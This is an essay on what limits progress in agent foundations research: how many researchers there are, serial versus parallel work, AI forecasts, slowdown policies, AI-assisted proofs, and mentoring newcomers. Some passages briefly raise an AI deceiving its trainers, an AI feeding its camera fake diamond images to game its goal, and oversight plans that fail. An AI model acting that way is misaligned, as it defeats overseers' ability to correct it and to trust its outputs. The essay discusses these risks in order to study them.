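# Bottlenecks to progress in agent foundations and proposed remedies

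## What agent foundations is and who works on it

Agent foundations is a small field of conceptual and mathematical research into what agents, goals, beliefs and abstractions are. Loosely, an agent is anything that acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others, though researchers disagree about the exact definition. Most people in the field care about these questions because of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. They suspect that nobody can solve that problem reliably without first knowing what it means for a system to want something.

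The field developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It now consists of a few very small organisations, some academics and a few independent researchers. It is distinct from empirical alignment research, which relies on experiments with existing AI models and employs far more people.

### Three of its questions

One question is how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. Textbook decision theory puts the agent outside the world. It receives observations, sends out actions, and picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility,

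$$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o),$$

where $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ given the action and $U(o)$ is how much the agent values that outcome. AIXI, a theoretical ideal of a learning agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, has this shape. It considers every computable environment it might be in, and none of those environments contains AIXI, because AIXI itself is not computable.

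A program running on a real computer has no such separation from its surroundings. The world is larger than its memory, so it cannot hold a full model of the world. It also cannot hold a full model of itself, since that model would have to contain itself. An agent made of code may also be able to work out in advance what it will do, which breaks the formula. Suppose it becomes certain that it will take a five-dollar note and leave a ten-dollar one. The probability of any outcome given that it takes the ten is then undefined, because the agent considers taking the ten impossible. Classical logic does not solve this, since a false premise implies everything, including "if I take the ten, I get nothing". An agent that trusts this implication takes the five. Researchers call this subject embedded agency, and they want an account of "what would happen if I did otherwise" that works in such cases.

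Any reasoner with limited time to think will be uncertain about some logical facts. The axioms of probability don't allow for this. They give every provable statement a probability of 1 and require $P(A) \le P(B)$ whenever $A$ implies $B$, so a reasoner can only obey them by knowing all the consequences of its beliefs. Yet it is sensible to give a probability of one in ten that some far-off digit of π is a 7, even though arithmetic already determines the digit. In 2016, MIRI researchers gave a partial answer called logical induction. They treated probabilities as prices for bets on mathematical statements, and required that no trader with an efficient strategy could make unlimited profits from those prices while risking only a limited loss. They proved that an algorithm can meet this requirement, but theirs is far too slow for practical use. The problem matters for an AI that designs a more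 capable successor. The AI would already be as capable as the successor if it could predict exactly what the successor will think, so it has to form reasonable beliefs about a program it cannot simulate.

Another question is what it means for an agent to have a goal. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that an agent whose preferences obey a few consistency axioms acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. The theorem doesn't specify what that function is about. Suppose an AI is meant to produce as much diamond as possible. If its builders define the goal over its observations, it can succeed by feeding its own camera pictures of diamonds. If they define it over the world, they have to write it in terms of a particular model of the world, such as one built from the atoms of classical physics. When the AI later learns quantum mechanics, its goal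 may no longer refer to anything. It would need a rule for identifying diamond in the new model, and it isn't clear how to write one.

### Why alignment might need the answers

The essay *Why Agent Foundations?* starts from a deliberately crude plan for alignment in which people label actions or outcomes as good or bad, then train an AI to seek the good ones. People will sometimes label bad things as good, so training will favour whatever looks good to them. Even with perfect labels, the system may learn a goal that matches the labels in training but not in other situations. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but humans use condoms to prevent pregnancy.

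Both failures look like success at first glance and stay mild until the system optimises hard. Goodhart's law then applies, meaning that a proxy stops being a good proxy once it becomes the target. The standard illustration is a Soviet factory that made tiny, useless nails when it was paid by the number of nails and lumps of steel when it was paid by weight.

A pessimist might conclude that every target is a proxy and every proxy eventually fails. The essay's counterexample comes from secure electronics. Engineers worry that a device leaks its internal signals by radio, so they design it to have zero correlation between the leaked signal and the internal one. An adversary can still recover information with more elaborate statistics. To see how, let the internal signal $X$ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and let the leak be $Y = X^2$. The correlation is zero, yet an eavesdropper who sees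 $Y = 0$ knows $X$ exactly. Now suppose that the engineers require zero mutual information instead:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = 0.$$

This holds only when $X$ and $Y$ are independent, so no method, however clever, can extract information about $X$ from $Y$. The essay calls a formulation that withstands this kind of pressure a "True Name".

Alignment would need True Names for harder concepts. A robust definition of human values, or of something that reliably points to them, would fix the bad labels. A definition of corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it, might also fix them. Robust definitions of "optimiser" and "goal" would let researchers inspect a trained system for unintended goals. People who try to write such definitions soon find that they first need to define abstraction, world models, counterfactuals and embeddedness, which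 are the subject matter of agent foundations.

The mutual information example refutes the claim that every formal target must fail. It is weaker evidence that the concepts alignment needs have True Names, because a leak is a relation between two well-described random variables, and nobody has a comparable description of human values. Practical success has also come before theory. Markets and reputation fixed the nail problem without a mathematical theory of markets, and one-time pads (a method of encryption) were intuitively secure long before anyone could prove it. *Why Agent Foundations?* replies that alignment might also succeed by luck, but that people repeatedly got markets and encryption wrong by accident, with serious consequences. It adds that without the right formulation, nobody would notice a failure in an AI until too late.

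I think this reply is only as strong as its premise that people will get few chances to correct their mistakes, and agent foundations researchers disagree with many empirical alignment researchers about that premise.

 

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, sets out the assumptions behind the standard practice of repeatedly adjusting a model's outputs. These include assumptions that progress will be generally smooth, that a model will not manage to deceive its trainers on the first attempt, and that training for wanted behaviour also removes unwanted behaviour. Someone who accepts all of these assumptions has little need for True Names, but the essay's argument will be much more persuasive to someone who expects a capable system to pass every test until it no longer has to.

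In a 2023 dialogue with Nora Ammann and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel about how to strengthen the field, Matt MacDermott made a shorter case. He argued that most accounts of how AI could go badly wrong involve agents pursuing goals people don't want them to pursue, that existing formal theories of agency help little in understanding or avoiding this, and that better theories seem achievable. He expected people to disagree mainly with the last step. His own reason for believing it was modest, namely that few person-hours had gone into the attempt and he saw little evidence so far that it could not work.

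### The narrow and the broad sense

"Agent foundations" long meant the kind of work MIRI did, which drew mostly on decision theory and logic. MacDermott, Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel called this the "old-school" type and used "agent foundations" more broadly, for any conceptual or formal work towards understanding agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment. By their definition, a specialist in information theory or complexity science could belong to the field without working on logical uncertainty. Gietelink Oldenziel wondered whether the wider field needed a new name, and relayed suggestions such as "mathematical alignment" and "agent mechanics".

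Ammann argued for the wide sense because every scientific approach leaves out detail, and nobody knows in advance which details of something as messy as agency are safe to leave out. Several approaches to the same phenomenon can correct one another if the researchers using them stay in contact. So she wanted the field to be broad in its methods and assumptions but narrow in its leading questions. She had also seen some researchers drift into puzzles about agency that they never connected to the risks from AI.

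The broad sense fits current work better. Research on natural abstractions, for example, is about whether different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts, and the learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt to develop a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AIs. Both go beyond the older work on decision theory and logic, but they are clearly about what agents are and how they represent the world.

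### MIRI's programme and its end

MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities concerned with existential risk and clear thinking. In 2013 it made agent foundations its focus, and in 2017 it shifted its main effort to alignment projects that relied heavily on engineering.

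The agent foundations work went through three eras, centred on Yudkowsky (2001 to 2013), Benya Fallenstein (2014 to 2016) and Scott Garrabrant (from 2017). The people changed almost completely at each transition. The emphasis moved from how an agent reasons about itself, to how it can be part of its world, to abstraction. The subject continued despite the turnover, which could suggest that different people, starting afresh, converge on the same questions. The turnover also means that few people stayed to pass their experience on to the next group.

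Garrabrant's era began in 2017, the year MIRI turned its main effort to newer projects, so agent foundations was a secondary programme for its last seven years there. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led the institute, wrote that the newer research had "largely failed", but MIRI did not revive agent foundations. By MIRI's account, the team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and the institute made no effort to expand it. In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities.

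In June 2024, MIRI announced in its newsletter that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team, but as AI capabilities advanced quickly, they grew more pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in the time available. MIRI's leadership considered changing the team's focus, or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funds, but decided against both. Abram Demski (2024), a member of the team, wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" it.

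MIRI (2024) gave the wider reasoning in its end-of-year update, writing that alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". The institute now considered catastrophe extremely likely unless governments agreed to suspend frontier AI research. Lack of money does not seem to have forced the decision, since MIRI projected reserves of $16 million at the end of 2024, enough for just over two years.

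Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the general shift. In a footnote to the strategy update, Lisa Thiergart argued that MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term was research, and that its experience in agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for regulation. Another objection seems to me harder to answer. A reader commented under the MIRI newsletter that a pause in AI development is only worth having if people use the extra time, so an institute that campaigns for one has reason to support the research people would do during it.

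Someone at MIRI replied in the same discussion that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and was open to more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. By 2026 MIRI's attention was largely elsewhere. Its *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), for example, introduces a running commentary on AI news for general readers.

How much this history should count against the field depends on how much work was done. MIRI had only about four publicly active agent foundations researchers on average over the decade to 2021, or about forty researcher-years in total. That is very little for a subject this hard, and it supports MacDermott's point that few people have tried. But Soares and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would answer the questions soon enough, and the small number of past researchers does not remove that doubt.

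### How many people work on it

The field's measured size depends on whether researchers are counted by employer or by topic. In September 2025, organisations working on technical AI safety had the equivalent of about 620 full-time staff. Only eight of these (1.3%) were at organisations whose main subject is agent foundations: five at Dovetail, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal. MIRI previously had ten, more than these three combined, although that figure may include technical staff outside its agent foundations team. Technical AI safety roughly doubled in size between 2022 and 2025, while agent foundations lost MIRI, its largest employer.

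Arb Research made its estimates by topic instead. The table gives those for the theoretical programmes closest to agent foundations, with paper counts from the review's *Theory* page.

| Research programme | Aim | FTEs | Papers listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Clarify and formalise agency, optimisation, decision theory and related concepts | No figure | 10 |
| Tiling agents | Keep an agent's goals intact when it modifies itself | 1–10 | 4 |
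| Natural abstractions | Explain how minds form concepts and how to translate between them | 1–10 | 10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents that covers humans and AIs | 3 | 6 |
| Behaviour alignment theory | Predict and prove properties of powerful agents, such as power-seeking | 1–10 | 10 |
| Other corrigibility | Find obstacles to AI systems that accept correction | 1–10 | 9 |
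| High-actuation spaces | Infer a system's goals without relying on the details of its hardware | 1–10 | 7 |

Tiling agents, natural abstractions and the learning-theoretic agenda total between 5 and 23 FTEs. Including the last three rows, which belong to the field only on a broad definition, raises the total to between 8 and 53. These totals leave out anyone working under the heading "agent foundations" itself, and they probably count some people twice. Demski appears under both agent foundations and tiling agents, and John Wentworth appears under both natural abstractions and behaviour alignment theory.

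The counts by employer and by topic agree fairly well where they cover the same group. CORAL, the home of the learning-theoretic agenda, has two FTEs by employer and three by topic. The counts differ more for people without an organisation. The count by employer omits Wentworth and David Lorell, the main figures in natural abstractions. It also omits Demski and Garrabrant since they left MIRI, though both appear as authors in Arb Research's lists for 2025. So MIRI's ten lost FTEs were salaried posts, and the number of people doing the research may have fallen by much less.

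Either method can easily miss academics. Arb Research counts ten works under agent foundations, and Cole Wyeth wrote or co-wrote at least four of them, with Hutter among his co-authors, yet neither is among the eight researchers listed there. Arb's reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, used only public papers and posts, and acknowledge that they mostly capture work that is already easy to write up. This approach probably misses a larger share of the work in a slow theoretical field than in an experimental one.

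The first four rows of the table list fifteen different people. These lists are not meant to be complete, and they leave out Wyeth, Hutter and Garrabrant. A reasonable guess is therefore that the field in its broad sense has a few dozen people, perhaps a quarter of them employed by an organisation dedicated to this work.

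## Time and the limits of working in parallel

Some of the few dozen researchers in agent foundations think the field is shorter of time than of people, because parts of the work are serial, meaning that the steps must be done in order. Adding people does not shorten serial work, though it can shorten parallel work, whose steps several people can do at once.

Nate Soares applied this distinction to alignment in a 2022 note on differential technological development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. He was answering researchers who justify advancing AI capabilities by saying their work advances alignment even more.

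His toy model assumes that aligning AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that different people can do simultaneously, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, which can run side by side but cannot be shortened. If AGI is 26 years away, the project succeeds with a year to spare. Research that brings AGI forward by two years makes the project fail, even if it also completes all 900 parallel researcher-years.

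Soares put the study of existing AI systems near the parallel end because, with good enough tools for looking inside a system, many researchers could each examine part of how it thinks. He put theories of minds and optimisation at the serial end because they depend on finding the right concepts. In the worst case, the field has to wait for a new generation to learn a half-right framework, understand it well enough to see its faults, and replace it while still young. Soares saw this pattern in the development of analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics. He argued that if alignment needs three such rounds, no amount of talent will fit them into five years.

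Soares also expected a few years at best between the first rudimentary AGI and the point where alignment has to work. He argued that even if alignment attracts money and brilliant people once a misaligned system exists, they will add researcher-years but not calendar years. He concluded that serial labour is the bottleneck.

### Objections to the argument

One reader of the note pointed out that all its examples come from mathematics and theory, where work is unusually serial. Engineering can absorb many more people, as rapid technological progress in wartime shows. A defender of Soares answered that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, since nobody can say even in principle how to do it, and that engineers could work in parallel once someone had found a framework. This is a fair answer for agent foundations, but for alignment as a whole it assumes that a framework has to come first,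 which many empirical researchers deny.

Another reader found the argument convincing only if success requires a comprehensive theory. People might instead develop a practical craft of alignment that works for existing AI systems, then use those systems to improve the craft before building stronger ones. The reader called this "alignment escape velocity". The craft would have to stay ahead of capabilities at every step, so developers would probably have to agree to wait when it falls behind.

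Some steps in the serial chain of research might also depend on advances in AI systems. A commenter gave the example of image-recognition networks. The features learned by small networks trained on handwritten digits are hard to interpret, while those learned by larger networks trained on photographs mostly make sense to people. Some interpretability research therefore could not have begun until the larger networks existed. For work like this, an advance in capabilities leaves less time for research but also makes the next step possible. The example applies less to agent foundations, where few open questions depend on having a better model to examine.

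A commenter also questioned the size of the effect. Almost everything a researcher does has some effect on when AGI arrives, and the commenter suspected that other effects of the work often matter more. Soares's model doesn't settle this, because it shows that a two-year acceleration can be fatal but doesn't include an estimate of how much acceleration a typical project causes. This gap is not important for the question of what limits agent foundations, since the field could be short of serial time whether or not any particular capabilities paper makes the shortage worse.

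### What extra people can do

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a program runs on several processors, and the same arithmetic applies to people. If one person would need $s$ years for the serial steps and $p$ years for the parallel ones, $n$ people need

$$T(n) = s + \frac{p}{n}.$$

The table shows how long an invented project would take with different numbers of people, and how long it would take if someone found a way to halve the serial steps. One person working alone would need 20 years, 12 of them for serial steps.

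| People | Years with 12 serial years | Years with 6 serial years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 14 |
| 2 | 16 | 10 |
| 4 | 14 | 8 |
| 10 | 12.8 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 12.1 | 6.1 |

Four people would finish the project in 14 years. Adding a fifth person would save less than five months, and no number of people could finish in under 12 years, because the serial steps take that long. Halving the time those steps take would let the same four people finish in 8 years.

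The length of a serial step is often not fixed in research, although the law treats it as fixed. Suppose a step consists of finding the right definition, and one person has the same chance of finding it every year and takes 12 years on average. Four people searching independently would take three years on average. The next step still can't start until someone succeeds, but extra people make that happen sooner. They help much less if the 12 years are spent building an understanding that each person has to acquire for themselves. They also help less if everyone tries the same approach, which is a practical reason for the variety that Nora Ammann wanted.

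### How much of the work is serial

No one seems to have measured this for foundational research, so the evidence consists of historical cases and researchers' judgement. Soares's favourite cases are Albert Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's reconstruction of algebraic geometry. He thought each required someone to withdraw for years and rethink the basic concepts. These cases show that some theories came about this way, but not how often, since he chose them because they fit.

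The theory of computation is a closer comparison. *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* argues that Archimedes could have worked out almost none of it, but that once people had a definition of computation that captured what they wanted to engineer, they could make progress on important questions without checking the definition against the world again. Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and Emil Post each published such a definition in 1936, and the three proved to be equivalent. Since they did this in the same year, they had probably all needed the same groundwork, the mathematical logic of the preceding decades. More logicians in 1900 might have laid that groundwork sooner, but they could not have skipped it.

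Sometimes nobody can tell in advance what groundwork a problem needs. Thane Ruthenis, an independent agent foundations researcher, imagines someone trying to build modern AI before the invention of calculus. They might get as far as describing AI as a search for programs that explain data. But that description wouldn't lead them to gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters in the direction that reduces its errors. Someone would have to invent calculus first, probably for unrelated reasons. The only general remedy Ruthenis sees is to explore mathematics in every direction. That work could be done in parallel, but he thinks it would take the whole of humanity.

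The history of agent foundations offers little evidence on how much of the work must be done in sequence. MIRI's research moved through its main subjects one after another, but MIRI had so few researchers at a time that it never came close to the point where extra people stop helping. It is plausible that a large share of this kind of work must be done in sequence, which would limit what a field of a thousand could do but is a weaker reason for a field of a few dozen to stay that size.

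### How much time there is

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades, partly because they are about different events. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is among the forecasters who give early dates. His evidence, collected in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026), includes rapid progress on tests of the skills that AI research requires, such as reproducing a paper's results from its published code. The news site The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he put the chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028.

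Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, meaning roughly a system that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work alone for days or weeks. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the alignment organisation Redwood Research put the chance of this at about 6%, but thought AI at least that capable was plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

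The slowest of the recent forecasts uses the most demanding definition. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050. The institute also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

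If the invented project began at the end of 2026, four people would finish it at the end of 2040, and no number of people could finish before the end of 2038. Both dates are too late for Clark's forecast and for Redwood's ten years, but well before the median expert's forecast. Soares's 25-year chains would end in 2051, too late for all three. These durations are made up, and the field isn't starting from nothing. Still, someone who agrees with Clark has to believe that the remaining serial work is very short, that AI will shorten it, or that people will slow AI down.

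The researcher Ruthenis published an essay with "Radical Optimism on Agent Foundations" in its title on 22 December 2023, according to his listed posting dates. He expected his own theoretical work to lead to a robust solution to alignment in good time, with 2030 as a rough deadline and solid intermediate results by the end of 2025, which has now passed. The 2030 deadline also covered the stage of hiring many mathematicians and engineers, so he expected the theory itself to take less time.

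In September 2025 Ruthenis reviewed this expectation in *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* and was "pretty satisfied" with how it was turning out. But his aim had changed by then. He now thought the full alignment problem involved too much research that people could not do in parallel, with too few competent researchers and too little time. He proposed building a powerful, human-readable world model that would not be an agent. People could use it to find, for example, a way to enhance human intelligence or a solution to alignment.

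He split the work into three problems. One was learning abstractions from data, where he considered the theory well developed and credited John Wentworth and David Lorell with very promising progress. Another was recognising a known abstraction in different data, which he understood conceptually but had no formal theory for. The third was dividing raw data into sets from which a system could learn abstractions, and he had only preliminary ideas for this. In a later progress update, he estimated a 50% chance of having the necessary theory within 2027 and an 80% chance by the end of 2028. He was still working out how to mathematically define the kind of world-model he wanted, and he expected that to take until some time in 2027.

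By an outsider's standard, the 2023 expectation was too optimistic. At the end of 2025, Ruthenis had a plan and a well-developed theory for one problem out of three, on a route he had chosen because the original problem looked like it would take too long. He would probably disagree that the expectation was too optimistic, and he acknowledges that nobody has a measure of progress that could settle the matter. One researcher's schedule is weak evidence about the field, but his delays came in finding definitions, as one would expect from Soares's argument.

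### Slowing AI development

Slowing AI development directly adds calendar time, and by late 2026 two leading developers publicly favoured some form of slowdown. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires most of its basic abilities. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first and that no safety incident had caused the delay. He was prepared to extend it if the safeguards were not ready by January. Smaller-scale internal research continued and would make up for part of the lost time.

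Amodei also called for federal legislation, because he thought voluntary measures would not bind every company. His proposals included risk assessments before each new training run, mandatory outside testing, and independent assessors with the same access as employees. A few hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence.

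A coordinated slowdown needs a measure of speed. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key to coordinating an AI slowdown*, reported a proposal from Jakub Pachocki to use perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives probability $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ to each successive piece of a text of length $N$, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right).$$

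A perplexity of 10 means that a model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. *AI #196* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI published how its pretraining perplexity had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity is easy to compute, and the results are hard to dispute when everyone uses the same text. It doesn't capture abilities that a model gains in later training, so a company could keep to a perplexity limit and still make its models more capable.

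The time involved so far is small, since six weeks is about 1% of the 12 serial years in the invented project. The delay may not have cost Anthropic much. The Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság noted in *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) that only 27% of the company's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went on serving paying users, and that slower development could therefore help its finances. That makes further delays easier to imagine, but accepting a six-week delay that might pay for itself is poor evidence of willingness to accept one of several years.

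A slowdown also has powerful opponents. President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes part of the most common argument against an American slowdown, which is that China would take the lead. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from the outputs of American models or copy proven American methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to learn from and copy. Limits on computing power or on automated AI research would shrink the American lead substantially but probably not eliminate it. Longer testing before release might preserve the lead.

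For agent foundations, these two policies differ in how much time they add before a dangerous system exists. Holding back finished models for testing adds almost none, because a company can keep developing new ones in the meantime. Limits on computing power or automated research do add time. But ChinaTalk estimates that the American lead is at most a little over a year, and theoretical work that has to be done in sequence may take a decade. A slowdown that long would almost certainly have to include China.

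Even a long slowdown would help only if people used it for the serial work. Anthropic reassigned dozens of engineers during its delay, with more than 100 other employees to follow. They went to compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, which may be a good use of them but isn't research into what agents are.

### Using AI for theory

AI could also shorten the serial steps themselves, because a model can work through a long argument faster than a person and doesn't need years of training in each new subject. In 2026 this became a serious possibility in mathematics. Simon Willison (2026) described ten results that OpenAI obtained with an unreleased model, on problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI put the cost of each at less than $2,000. Willison pointed out that OpenAI didn't disclose how many other problems the model had failed to solve for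 the same money.

The most striking result followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from a family of well-understood exceptions. This would tightly constrain how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

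The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct within a day. Dozens of people had compiled the proof's 17 million lines, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. Two comparison tools also found an exact match between the theorem Alpöge proved and the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics.

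Alpöge gave Claude a large share of the credit. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he wrote that Claude had "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he was presenting the argument before mastering a large area of the mathematics around it. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he credited Claude with choosing the length of a chain of constructions called theta lifts. His timeline of the mathematical steps covers only October and November.

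An AI system helped to shorten what might have taken a specialist many years of education and work, but people still needed time to understand the result. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證* (2026) reported that on 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, so models may also help people understand such results.

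The Riemann hypothesis was nevertheless an ideal problem for a machine. Mathematicians had agreed on its exact statement for more than a century and a half, experts had already written it in Lean, and a computer could check a proof. Agent foundations often lacks an exact statement to prove. If nobody has a definition of "goal" that covers the cases people care about, a proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from a proposed definition, but not that the definition is right.

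Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains why checking matters so much. On large software projects with good tests, an AI can see that a test has failed and try again, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. On many other kinds of task, poor judgement holds the models back because they have trouble recognising their own mistakes.

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, two case studies in which they gave AI agents the questions behind machine-learning papers that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases in an experimental subject can't establish much about theory, but they fit the pattern in which models can carry out research long before they can judge which results are worth having.

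Some testimony from within agent foundations is more encouraging. Abram Demski said that "Claude 4.8" had passed a tipping point for him, after which he could "just keep going and keep making progress" in a new sense, according to a report by the organisers of the AFFINE alignment seminar. Demski has worked on these questions for years, so he is well placed to judge when a model's mathematics is useful and when it misses the point. But his remark is an impression, and it doesn't show how much faster he works, or whether the model contributes concepts or only helps him develop his own.

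The AFFINE organisers are less hopeful. They expect models to keep improving fastest at research within an established framework, where good performance is easy to reward. People also struggle to evaluate intellectual work they could not do themselves. The organisers therefore think progress will come to depend on people who can find the right questions and state them clearly.

For example, Ruthenis expects in his roadmap that once he has a mathematical definition of a good world-model, AI will speed up the design of an algorithm that produces such a model, help make the algorithm efficient, and write the code almost instantly. He doesn't expect the same help with the definition, which he considers the most difficult step and is still working on. Making the algorithm efficient might also require an insight that nobody knows to look for.

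In the invented project, AI that took over all the parallel work would still leave 12 years of serial work. If half of those years went to long proofs and calculations, and AI made these almost instantaneous, four people could finish in 8 years even without help on the parallel work. The value of AI to agent foundations therefore depends heavily on how much of the field's serial work is proving and how much is defining, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

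AI assistance could also shorten the time available. Clark's forecast rests on the same kind of progress that makes Claude useful to Demski, and AI research has far more people, money and ready-made tests than agent foundations does. If models speed up both fields, they have to speed up the theory more than the development of the technology it is meant to make safe. A model that is much better at checkable work than at finding concepts would speed up AI development more.

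## Training newcomers when senior researchers are few

As long as AI models are better at proving things than at finding the right concepts, people have to find those concepts. They learn to do this slowly, and largely from senior researchers, meaning people of any age or title who can set a research direction and supervise others in it. A field of a few dozen people may have only about ten senior researchers.

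### What a senior researcher passes on

Papers contain definitions, theorems and finished arguments. They rarely include the author's reasons for choosing the problem, or the approaches he or she tried and abandoned. Researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to judge which problems and approaches are worth pursuing.

*Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (Wentworth, 2022) advises additional researchers above all to work on the field's most important problems. John Wentworth expected that most people who weren't already convinced would have to learn this from hard experience, as he had. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about seven years at MIRI, goes further in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*. He thinks the field has never stated its important problems well, so no list of them exists and newcomers cannot find them by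 reading.

Benson-Tilsen's main exercise is a game called builder-breaker, in which one side proposes a way to make a safe AI and the other looks for the reason it must fail. He wants newcomers to play it five or ten times as much as they otherwise would, starting with complete plans, because the difficulty can lie in how a plan's components fit together. Suppose someone proposes an AI that only answers questions and a human overseer who checks the answers. Someone studying the AI may assume that the overseer catches bad answers, while someone studying the overseer assumes that the AI gives answers a human can judge. Both components look manageable, but nobody is working on the hard part. A senior researcher who has broken many such plans may see this in an hour, while a newcomer could lose months.

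A supervisor can also see when someone is avoiding the problem. Johannes Mayer, who has tried to teach alignment research, wrote in a comment on AFFINE's fundraising proposal for a training seminar, *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), that his main difficulty was getting people to seriously attempt the hard questions. They drifted to a tractable problem that didn't matter much, or studied linear algebra, which may be hard but has a clear path.

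Close supervision has a drawback in a field where nobody knows the right approach, because newcomers also pick up their mentor's mistakes. Benson-Tilsen has seen people go for years without questioning an assumption that determined everything they worked on. So he advises mentors to be firm but abstract, like a climbing coach who tells a climber to try more varied methods instead of pointing to the next foothold.

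Researchers disagree about whether anyone can teach taste deliberately. In the discussion under Alex Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations*, one reader argued that nobody really understands what taste is or how to get it, and that pressure for quick feedback would push people towards whatever is easy to check. The reader cited Einstein, who was puzzled by the behaviour of light at 16 but had nothing to publish on it for about ten years. Another reader thought that taste wasn't so mysterious, that acquiring it took a lot of effort, and that the field had to try. If the second reader is right, exercises such as builder-breaker could replace some of a senior researcher's time. Otherwise, newcomers may need years of contact with someone who already has taste, or may have to develop it alone.

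### The arithmetic of supervision

Suppose a field has 10 senior researchers who each take on 2 newcomers a year, and 5% of newcomers eventually become senior researchers. Each year's 20 newcomers eventually yield one senior researcher. If one senior researcher also leaves each year, the field doesn't grow.

More generally, let $S$ be the number of senior researchers, $m$ the number of newcomers each takes on per year, $p$ the chance that a newcomer becomes senior, and $q$ the share of senior researchers who leave each year. Ignoring the time that training takes, the yearly change is

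$$\Delta S = S\,(mp - q).$$

The field grows only if $mp$ is larger than $q$, and in the example both are 0.1. Persuading one senior researcher to stay is then worth as much as supervising 20 newcomers for a year, so retention matters at least as much as recruitment in a small field.

The obvious way to grow the field faster is for each senior researcher to take on more people. The table shows how likely each newcomer must be to become a successor for the ten senior researchers to keep producing one a year.

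| Newcomers per senior researcher | Newcomers in total | Chance each newcomer needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 2 | 20 | 5% |
| 4 | 40 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 80 | 1.25% |

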